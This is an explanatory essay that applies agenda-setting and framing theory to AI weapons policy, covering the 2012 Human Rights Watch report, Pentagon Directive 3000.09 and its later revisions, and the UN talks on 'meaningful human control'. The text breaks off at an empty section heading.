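# How advocacy campaigns set the timing and framing of government AI policy

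## How issues reach governments and what a frame is

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, get a government's attention. Political scientists have traced it in many fields, including health, transport, energy and now artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2012, human rights groups, academics and AI company staff have issued reports, test results, open letters and resignation letters about AI, and several times a government has acted on the same problem within days or months. Such an act is called a reactive policy. The main examples concern autonomous weapons, face recognition and frontier AI. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Face recognition software compares a face with stored images to confirm an identity or find a match. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at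 a given time.

A campaign sometimes produces the policy that follows it. But governments also act for reasons of their own, and campaigners who watch a government closely can publish just as it is about to act, so the order of events alone doesn't show that the campaign produced the policy. To tell these cases apart, we need a theory of how issues get onto an agenda and a way to check whose description of the problem the government adopted.

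### Three streams and a window

The most widely used theory comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* dealt with the US federal government. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, Kingdon saw noticing problems, drawing up options and choosing between them as separate "streams" that can happen in any order. He rejected the idea that politicians notice a problem, officials draw up options and politicians then choose the best one.

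The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to believe the government should address. Officials face far more of these than they can attend to, and importance alone does not decide which ones they consider. Statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events all draw attention to a problem, as do people who can tell a persuasive story about it.

Solutions develop slowly in the policy stream. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page reproduces Kingdon's description of a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, often for years. He called this the "policy primeval soup". The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable, and compatible with the specialists' values and the likely views of elected politicians. Many were first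 proposed to solve a different problem.

The politics stream covers elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. A problem can go unaddressed for years, even when everybody recognises it and a good solution is ready, because the people in power do not want to deal with it.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon called the people who do use them "policy entrepreneurs". They are politicians or group leaders with a favourite solution and the patience to hold on to it. In his words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Drawing on the same theory, Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers already know that a solution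 exists.

A weapons directive or an international agreement takes more than a week to write from nothing. When a government responds to a campaign with one that quickly, it has very probably taken a text from the policy stream, where officials or outside specialists had been working on it for some time. The campaign may still have mattered a great deal, by bringing the text the attention it lacked.

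Kingdon's theory was meant to explain how issues get onto the agenda, but many issues go no further, which matters for the AI cases. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits the policy window into an "agenda window", from which a proposal emerges, and a "decision window", in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether it becomes policy. A minister's speech that echoes a campaign is evidence only that the issue has passed through the agenda window.

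The framework's other weakness is that its concepts are loosely defined. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) counts 334 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and repeats an earlier review's complaint that its users share terms but don't agree on what they mean. After a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a solution and a political mood that seem to have come together shortly beforehand. The framework is a good guide to where to look, but it cannot by itself establish whether a particular campaign made a difference.

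### Long calm, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two other American political scientists, asked why most policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* says their "punctuated-equilibrium" theory aims to explain how the same institutions produce both the many small adjustments and the sharp breaks. Legislators can attend to only a few matters at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists. Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly when one group of specialists controls both the accepted description of an issue and access to the bodies that decide it.

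Civilian nuclear power in the United States was their leading case. For about two decades after the Second World War, a small circle of federal officials, members of Congress and companies ran it, and the public mostly heard about cheap energy and progress. The circle lost its monopoly after critics recast nuclear power as a danger and took the issue to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees where the industry had fewer allies.

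"Venue shopping" means moving an issue to a friendlier decision-making body. It can matter more than winning an argument in the original venue. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in 1991 that a change of venue "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes" (quoted in Hudson, *Subsystem collapse*). A group that fails to persuade a defence ministry can try the United Nations, and one that fails in a national legislature can try a city council. Its opponents can also change venue. For example, a company that loses in the cities can ask a national government to override them, which is called preemption in the United States.

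Bursts of change often begin with a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland examined why some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed the political agenda and others did not. According to Signé's summary of Birkland's later work, whether a disaster opens a window depends largely on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Kingdon had similarly noticed that a big event holds attention mainly when it confirms a worry people already had.

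A damning test result or a public resignation can work in much the same way as an oil spill, except that someone chooses the date. A campaigner with a finished report may well hold it until a committee hearing. Such timing is part of a campaigner's skill, but it makes their influence harder to measure, because some of the reports that appear just before a government acts come from people who knew it was going to act.

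### The four parts of a frame

A government that takes up a problem also takes up a description of it, and that description narrows what the government will do. The standard definition of a frame comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). People frame an issue by making certain features of it prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though not every frame contains all four. His example was the cold war frame in American news, in which reporters treated a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed it on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

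A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of frame matters. A school installs face recognition cameras at its gates after a stranger wanders in, and two groups of parents take the issue to their legislators.

| Part of the frame | Safety group | Privacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Strangers can get into the school | The school logs every child's movements |
| Cause | Staff cannot watch every entrance | The school bought the system without asking families |
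| Moral judgement | Adults owe children protection | Children should not have to trade their faces for an education |
| Remedy | More cameras, and better ones | No face recognition in schools |
| Likely law | Grants for cameras that meet an accuracy standard | A ban, with fines for schools that break it |

Both groups can agree on all the facts, including that the stranger got in, that the cameras work and that the system keeps a log.

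Now suppose that other parents test the cameras and find that they mistake one pupil in fifty for someone else. This helps the privacy group in the short run, but the parents have defined the problem as error, which the manufacturer can fix. If next year's model confuses only one pupil in fifty thousand, their objection no longer applies and the safety group's law looks better than before. Campaigners who base their case for a ban on mistakes set a standard that the product may later meet.

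There is good evidence that framing changes people's opinions. Entman cites survey work by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He also describes Kahneman and Tversky's experiment on an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. Among participants told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. Among those told that 400 people would die under the programme, which is the same outcome, 22 percent chose it. Participants in these studies saw only one framing, though, while a legislator usually hears from both sides. Other experiments have tested whether it helps to be heard first.

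Entman thought what a frame leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, he argued, news coverage offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so it got little coverage and won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to pursue it. AI campaigns can narrow a debate in the same way, whether or not anyone intends it.

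### What each kind of campaign supplies

A report supplies an argument. It has room for all four parts of a frame and can include draft legal language that an official may borrow, but few people outside the specialist community will read it.

A test produces a number, which spreads easily because a journalist or a senator can repeat it in one sentence. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) counts respected measurements of bias and error among the things that have made AI researchers persuasive. He notes that there were no comparable figures on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons, which armies had not yet deployed. A number also keeps attention on whatever the testers measured, as the school parents found.

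Open letters give a campaign the authority of the people who sign them. Belfield describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. By the time he wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. Readers can see who supports such a letter without following its technical argument. But a letter that thousands of people will sign cannot include much detail about remedies.

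Resigning makes a person's warning more credible because they have given something up to make it. Belfield uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", which means staying to press for change, and "exit", which means leaving. About 3,000 Google employees used voice in 2018 when they signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google announced within months that it would not renew the contract. People who exit lose that inside influence but gain credibility outside. They may also give up a large salary, since Belfield cites press reports of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for AI specialists with little or no industry experience. But the shortage of talent behind those salaries also makes it easier to find another job, so the sacrifice is sometimes smaller than it looks. A resignation also doesn't include a remedy unless the person leaving proposes one.

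All four tools probably work best early. Belfield expected the AI community's influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more partisan.

### Did the campaign trigger the policy?

Three questions help to separate a campaign that triggered a policy from one that merely preceded it.

1. Was the text already being drafted before the campaign began?
2. Do officials or official documents credit the campaign?
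3. Did the date or the content change afterwards?

Suppose a legislature bans face recognition in schools three weeks after a privacy group publishes a report. If the archives hold a draft of the ban from the previous spring, the ban did not originate with the report. The campaign may still have affected the timing, if the vote was due the following year and the speaker brought it forward. It may also have affected the substance, if the final law includes a clause on deleting stored images that matches the report's wording and is missing from the spring draft. Showing either effect requires an earlier timetable or draft for comparison, and governments often publish neither.

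Statements that credit a campaign with changing policy are easy to find but hard to trust. A politician may thank a popular campaign for a decision made long before. A defence ministry has good reason to deny that activists influenced it, so a lack of credit is weak evidence that a campaign had no effect. Campaigners aren't neutral either, because they have donors and members to satisfy. Documents from the time are better evidence than later recollections, and credit from an official who disliked the campaign is better evidence than credit from an ally.

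Another possibility is that something else prompted both sides to act. If the stranger at the school gate led to both the report and the law, the date of the vote will have shifted after the report but not because of it. Only testimony, internal papers, or statistical studies that compare the timing of public and official attention over long periods can help show whether this happened.

### What can outlast a campaign

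A campaign may trigger a policy yet leave little behind, or shape the debate for decades without triggering one. Four things can persist: the campaign's words, its definition of the problem, the policy instrument (a ban, a licence, a duty to report) and any institution the government created. The first three correspond roughly to parts of a policy "paradigm". *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) follows earlier scholars in using that term to include the words people use, their conception of the problem and the instruments they think suitable.

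Advocates can get their language into government documents without getting their definition of the problem adopted. Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government issued between 2016 and 2020. Advocates of AI ethics had won a striking amount of space in them, but most of the concrete problems and solutions were the traditional ones of technology policy, such as research funding, access to data, a skilled workforce and military competition. The documents often presented even "trustworthy" AI as a way to get more consumers to adopt the technology.

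Getting a term adopted still matters. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, points out that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks sounding less credible or not being understood at all. A policy instrument such as a ban is easier to undo, because a later majority can quickly repeal it. Institutions tend to last longer because they have staff, budgets and outsiders who rely on them. Theories of path dependence try to explain this kind of persistence. An institution's purpose can change, however. If the legislature in the invented case had appointed an inspector to enforce its ban on school cameras, and then repealed the ban five years later, the inspector might well stay in post and certify cameras instead.

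## The 2012 report on killer robots and the Pentagon directive

On Monday 19 November 2012, the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a 50-page report calling for a ban on a kind of weapon that did not yet exist. Two days later Ashton Carter, the US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the first public policy any country had announced on such weapons. The report almost certainly did not prompt the directive, which would have taken far longer than two days to write, although the dates make it look like a reaction. The two documents cover the same weapons but identify different problems with them.

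### What the campaigners argued

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) dealt with what it called "fully autonomous weapons", which some military and robotics experts expected within 20 to 30 years.

The report's main legal argument rested on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Both can be hard to apply. A man carrying a rifle across a field may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats, and a soldier judges which from the man's manner and what else is going on in the village. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because no formula settles how to weigh lives against military advantage. Human Rights Watch later summarised the report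 as finding that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet the law's key requirements on the most common kinds of modern battlefield.

The second argument was about accountability. If a robot kills a family by mistake, neither the commander who sent it out nor the programmer chose that target. The report warned that it might be unclear whom a court could hold responsible, which would weaken the law's power to deter. It also warned that human checks on killing would be lost. Robots feel no compassion for their victims, and an autocrat could turn them on his own people without worrying that they might refuse.

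The report's claim that autonomous weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants is partly a forecast, and better machines could prove it wrong. Better sensors would not resolve its objections about accountability and machines' lack of compassion, because those don't depend on how often the machines make mistakes.

At the report's launch, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who discussed both the report and the Pentagon directive on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, stressed how far the proposal went. It covered development as well as production and use, and it called for reviews, from the very start of development, of any component that could lead to a fully autonomous weapon. He saw it as an attempt to repeat the 1990s campaign against landmines. In April 2013, Human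 Rights Watch launched a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it also coordinated.

### How the directive works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) is an internal instruction on which weapons officials and officers may develop and who must approve them.

The directive's glossary counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" on its own, even when a human supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has already selected, although it may find, track and rank them itself and decide when to fire. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, or unguided or manually guided munitions.

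The central clause requires designers of both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment", though it defines fairly obscure terms such as "state transition matrix". Other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test the weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts, and a weapon must finish its attack within the time its operators intended, or stop or request further instructions.

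Three classes of weapon can go through the ordinary purchasing process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones. If one of these is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator, it must not start choosing new targets.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They may not select humans as targets.
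- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Everything else needs a senior review. Suppose a company offers the army a drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks any tank it recognises. The drone fits none of the three classes because it chooses its own targets and isn't defending a base. If the company redesigns it so that an operator picks each tank on a screen before the drone dives, it becomes semi-autonomous and no longer needs the review.

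The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the senior review. They must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. For the first approval, they check whether the design allows for human judgment and limits the consequences of failure, and whether there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. For the second, they need test results, trained operators and a full legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive all of these requirements except the legal review if the military need is urgent.

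The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as a War on the Rocks article on myths about the policy points out. The Pentagon could approve even one that targets people, if the three reviewers agreed.

The department had to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. The clause setting these deadlines cites a general Pentagon instruction on managing directives, which suggests that it was routine and had little to do with robots, although some readers saw great significance in the expiry date.

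### Two accounts of what could go wrong

The two documents divide most sharply when set out by Entman's four parts of a frame.

| Part of the frame | *Losing Humanity* | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines would decide whom to kill, which would endanger civilians | Weapons might strike people or things their operators did not mean to hit |
| Cause | Machines lack human judgement and compassion, and armies are giving them more autonomy | Malfunctions, human error, coding mistakes, jamming and hacking |
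| Moral judgement | People should never hand a machine the decision to kill | Commanders and operators owe appropriate care and must obey the law of war |
| Remedy | A treaty and national laws banning development, production and use | Testing, training and approval by senior officials |

The Pentagon calls the problem "unintended engagement", which it defines to include harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war permits. That definition covers some of the campaigners' concerns. But they would still consider it wrong to use a weapon that reliably found and killed only enemy soldiers, because a machine would have made the decision, whereas under the Pentagon's framing such a weapon is a success.

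The directive also assigns accountability by requiring people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so in accordance with the law. This makes clear who will be blamed if something goes wrong, but it doesn't answer the report's question of whether a court could fairly hold an officer responsible for a choice the machine made.

Both documents call for reviews from the earliest stage of development, but for opposite purposes. As Anderson explained, the campaigners wanted reviews to catch any technology that might fall under the ban, while the Pentagon wanted to check that people kept an appropriate role as weapons gradually became more automated.

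### Whether the report triggered the directive

The Pentagon must have begun drafting the directive before the report came out. The directive is fifteen pages long and assigns duties to ten officials or groups of officials, from the general counsel to the commanders of US forces around the world. Paul Scharre led the internal working group that drafted it and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His line-by-line commentary on the policy, Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, confirms the group's role. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, had also completed a study of autonomy in July 2012. That shows official interest in the subject before the campaign's report, though not that anyone was already writing rules for weapons.

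One of the documents in the directive's list of references is dated 26 September 2012, so someone was probably still editing the text in the last eight weeks before Carter signed it. It is harder to say when the work started. But the report came out only two days before the signing, which is good evidence that it did not cause the policy.

The report's summary and the directive both describe weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, but neither side had time to copy the phrase from the other's published text. More likely, both took it from specialists who had been discussing such weapons for years. Anderson describes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who had long pressed for a ban, as something of an intellectual inspiration for the Human Rights Watch report. The growing use of armed drones over the previous decade also gave both officials and campaigners a reason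 to think about what would come next.

There is little sign of official credit, the second test. All eight of the directive's references are to the Pentagon's own documents. Even Human Rights Watch, which had reason to claim a victory, noted in its 2013 response that the directive had followed its report by two days, but said only that the policy showed the United States shared its concern.

The report may still have affected the directive's date or content. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who supported a ban, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012) that the Pentagon had "quietly released" the policy as news of the report was spreading, and that its approach seemed "calculated to preempt" the report's main argument. An official with a nearly finished text and a critical report in the news might well have had it signed that week. But 21 November was the day before Thanksgiving,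 a poor time to publish anything meant to be widely read. Wittes (2012), in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*, did not bring it to readers of the national security site Lawfare until 27 November, the same day as Gubrud's post. Such a quiet release is some evidence against a hurried rebuttal. A signing schedule or a draft dated before 19 November could settle this. Without one, an effect on the date is possible but unproven, and an effect on the substance is unlikely because two days leave so little time to get a change past that many offices.

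### A moratorium, a green light or a sensible middle way

Human Rights Watch read the directive as "the world's first moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could generally develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered non-lethal force, and for the time being a human had to be "in the loop" for decisions to kill. The group considered the restriction weak because senior officials could waive it and it would expire within ten years unless the department renewed it. It wanted the restriction strengthened and made permanent.

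Gubrud thought this far too generous, though his first reaction to the directive was mixed. He approved of the decision to count supervised weapons as autonomous, and he saw some sensitivity to the idea of robots targeting people. He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." But he noticed that the directive required commanders to use autonomous weapons in accordance with its rules, which presumes that they will have some to use. By the following autumn, he was arguing in *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead* (2013) that people had widely mistaken the policy for a cautious one.

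Anderson and his co-author Matthew Waxman, also a law professor, welcomed the directive for much the same reason that Gubrud disliked it. They thought that nobody could predict how the technology would develop and that the line between automated and autonomous was too blurred to base a ban on, so it made more sense to set standards step by step as the weapons changed. Anderson also thought a ban could cause humanitarian harm if autonomous weapons turned out to make war less destructive, and he asked what qualified a human rights group to forecast technology decades ahead. He conceded that some would call "appropriate" a "weasel-word". On The Volokh Conspiracy he predicted that the directive's approach would prevail and said he didn't think it had serious competition.

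Gubrud describes the directive's text more accurately than Human Rights Watch does. The directive let three officials approve a weapon, which made it a permit system, and its ten-year limit was an administrative formality. For some time, though, the difference between a permit system and a moratorium was smaller in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no project had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or the department had waived the requirement. If the first explanation is right, the United States acted for at least seven years roughly as it would have under a moratorium, though it had not committed to one.

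### What survived the revisions

The directive did not lapse on its expiry date. The Department of Defense first amended it in May 2017, then replaced it in full on 25 January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official quoted by the department called this "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the new text revised the policy without radically changing it, and judged it an inadequate response to the dangers.

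The revised directive kept the clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" word for word. It also kept the basic structure of two rounds of senior approval, with exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive ones. Scharre's annotations show that some of the other changes tightened the policy and others loosened it.

Several changes made the policy stricter. Weapons must now operate within a set geographic area as well as a set period of time, which in Scharre's view rules out any autonomous weapon without both limits. Developers who substantially alter an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets must seek approval again. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review even if its operators mostly use it in another mode. The department also set up a permanent working group to help run the reviews, and tied the directive to the ethical principles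 for AI it adopted in 2020.

Other changes loosened the directive. The new text requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, where the old text required them to "ensure" it. Supervised autonomous weapons can now defend a base from a distance. Previously, there had to be people on site who could, for instance, shut down a faulty weapon by hand. These weapons can also protect uncrewed vehicles without senior approval.

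Scharre put the changes down mainly to developments inside the Pentagon and in the technology, above all the rise of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which took off in the year of the original directive. He suggested that one reason the central phrase stayed was that American diplomats had made it a centrepiece of their position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have sent a signal to other governments. This is an example of lock-in, where an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even when better choices exist. But officials could also have kept the phrase simply because it hindered nobody, since it doesn't specify how much judgment is enough.

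According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees within 30 days about any waiver of the directive's requirements, with the reasons and expected duration.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Former officials interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* had no doubt that the dispute shaped the memorandum,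 but it may have had less influence on the order to update the directive. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, noted that the department had already announced an update, and he saw more continuity than change.

The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met it. As late as July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as disputed. Meanwhile, the military has pressed ahead with its plans to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were setting dates for a new command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

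The argument over the rewrite has mostly stayed within the Pentagon's framing. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego objected that a hasty revision could weaken testing and curtail human judgment (Gallego, 2026). In the passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he praised the 2023 directive for making sure that weapons "function as expected and intended", and warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths and lost access to foreign bases. He was defending rules that Human Rights Watch had called inadequate three years earlier. A defense official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". The directive has never required this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can work without a human operator in the loop.

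The campaigners' moral language survives in Washington. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." She was behind some of the AI provisions in the Senate's draft of the 2026 defence bill. The draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, like Carter's directive, does not define that phrase.

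## Human control in the United Nations weapons talks since 2013

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, launched in London on 23 April 2013 and took its case for a treaty to the United Nations. Just over a year later, in May 2014, 87 governments met in Geneva for the first international talks on autonomous weapons. More than twelve years after those talks, governments have not adopted a treaty or agreed to negotiate one.

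### Thirteen months from launch to talks

On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council. He asked every country to stop testing, producing, transferring and using such weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them, and he proposed a high-level panel to work on those rules.

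The campaign was then five weeks old, but the report is dated 9 April, two weeks before the launch. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had also warned the General Assembly about robotic weapons in 2010. The campaigners probably influenced the report's content more than its timing. Heyns drew on *Losing Humanity* and, like Human Rights Watch, read the Pentagon's directive as a kind of moratorium, for which he commended the United States.

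Some governments told the council that the subject belonged in a forum on the law of war. France offered the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which it was chairing that year. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 15 November 2013 its members agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May.

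The campaign has a better claim to credit for this decision. Autonomous weapons had not been on the convention's agenda a year earlier, and the coalition had spent months lobbying for their inclusion. A mandate for talks is also short enough to draft in a few weeks, unlike a Pentagon directive. But the mandate committed governments to very little, and the change of venue had two drawbacks. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, and it deals with armed conflict, so police use of the weapons, which Heyns had been able to raise as a human rights matter, mostly dropped out of the discussion.

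### What the consensus rule does

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a proposal fails if a single member formally objects. The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a government that opposes a treaty can hold up agreement on the agenda, the number of meeting days or who may attend. Supporters of a text also weaken it in advance so that likely objectors will accept it.

The convention's members held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. By the end of 2019 they had spent 36 days on the subject in six years. Russia had insisted on cutting the 2019 sessions from ten days to seven. At the convention's five-yearly review conference in December 2021, a large group of countries asked for treaty negotiations but did not get them. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a "handful of major military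 powers" had repeatedly used the convention's consensus rule to block such proposals.

The wording of the group's mandates has moved a little closer to a treaty each time, though none of them uses the word "negotiate". In 2021 the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In November 2026 the members agreed to elaborate "an instrument".

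Governments have bypassed the CCW's consensus requirement before. After a disappointing CCW agreement on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Defenders of the CCW say that rules on autonomous weapons would mean little without the countries most likely to build such weapons. Critics answer that those countries are using the consensus requirement to block any rules.

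### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the campaign's central phrase, "meaningful human control", in an April 2013 paper on UK policy that called for such control over individual attacks. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges governments to check the legality of new weapons.

Richard Moyes, one of its directors, later explained the reasoning in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). He argued that nearly everyone would reject a machine that used force with no human control, but that a person who presses a button whenever a computer signals to fire, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any useful sense either. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the second case. Moyes wanted weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their users to have accurate information about the target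 and its surroundings. He also wanted people to be able to intervene in time, and someone to be accountable for the result. He said that another adjective could replace "meaningful".

"Meaningful human control" sounds close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a weapon can meet one standard and not the other. One example is the tank-hunting drone that would need the Pentagon's senior review. A commander who knows how the drone performed in tests and decides to launch it in a particular battle has exercised judgment. Whether the commander also has meaningful control over each attack depends on how large an area the drone searches, how long it stays there, and whether anyone can know what else it will encounter. The drone might meet that standard if it loitered for ten minutes over an empty desert, but probably not if it hunted for a day around a town.

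Many delegations used the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first meeting in 2014, and it gradually made its way into formal proposals. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the CCW to negotiate a treaty to ensure "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, meaning selecting and attacking targets. Several military powers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed the proposal.

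Governments objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" for different reasons. American diplomats argued that control differs from judgment. They said an operator might control every part of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, while an automated weapon might carry out a commander's considered intention more accurately than a manual one. Russia accepted that people should control weapons but said each country should decide how, and it dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law. In 2018 China objected that both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" were too general and needed clarification. Britain came to prefer "context-appropriate human involvement".

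The Americans make a fair point about language, but Moyes had designed his standard to exclude the operator they describe, who acts by reflex. The two sides differ in practice because requiring control over individual attacks would restrict which weapons an army could use, while the Pentagon's phrase leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

In 2019, CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles, which said that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons but avoided both phrases. The Dutch chair's later draft combined the two phrases, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

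The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the campaigners' phrase was popular largely because nobody had defined it precisely, so governments with different aims could all endorse it. Horowitz and Scharre had seen a danger in this vagueness a year earlier, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, because a standard that demanded more control than soldiers had ever had over a homing missile could outlaw weapons that armies had used for decades without much controversy.

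### The letters of 2015 and 2017

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter from AI researchers on autonomous weapons. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and thousands of specialists signed it, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" had spread from a small London group to leading figures in AI in a little over two years.

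The researchers said less than *Losing Humanity* about whether a robot could tell a farmer from a fighter, and more about an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so once a major power built them they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. Better target recognition does not weaken this argument and may strengthen it. The researchers also feared that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general. Their letter asked for a ban only on offensive weapons, which would not have affected missile defences.

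The CCW's members set up their formal expert group in December 2016, seventeen months after the letter. The letter drew a lot of press coverage and may have made that decision easier. But the convention's five-year cycle determined the date, and the informal meetings had already been heading towards such a group.

The second letter, addressed to the CCW and signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, appeared on 21 August 2017. It was timed for the day the new expert group had been due to meet for the first time, but the UN had cancelled that session because some governments had not paid their contributions. The founders complained about the cancellation, warned of weapons that despots and terrorists could use, and asked delegates to work twice as hard at their next meeting in November. They did not explicitly call for a ban, although newspapers widely reported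 that they had.

The November meeting went ahead on a date that officials had set before the letter came out, and it did not lead to negotiations. Neither letter passes the tests of timing or content very well. Their main effect was to show that many of the people building the technology shared the concerns of human rights groups, so diplomats could no longer dismiss those concerns as coming only from people who did not understand it.

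### Why the campaign started quickly and then stalled

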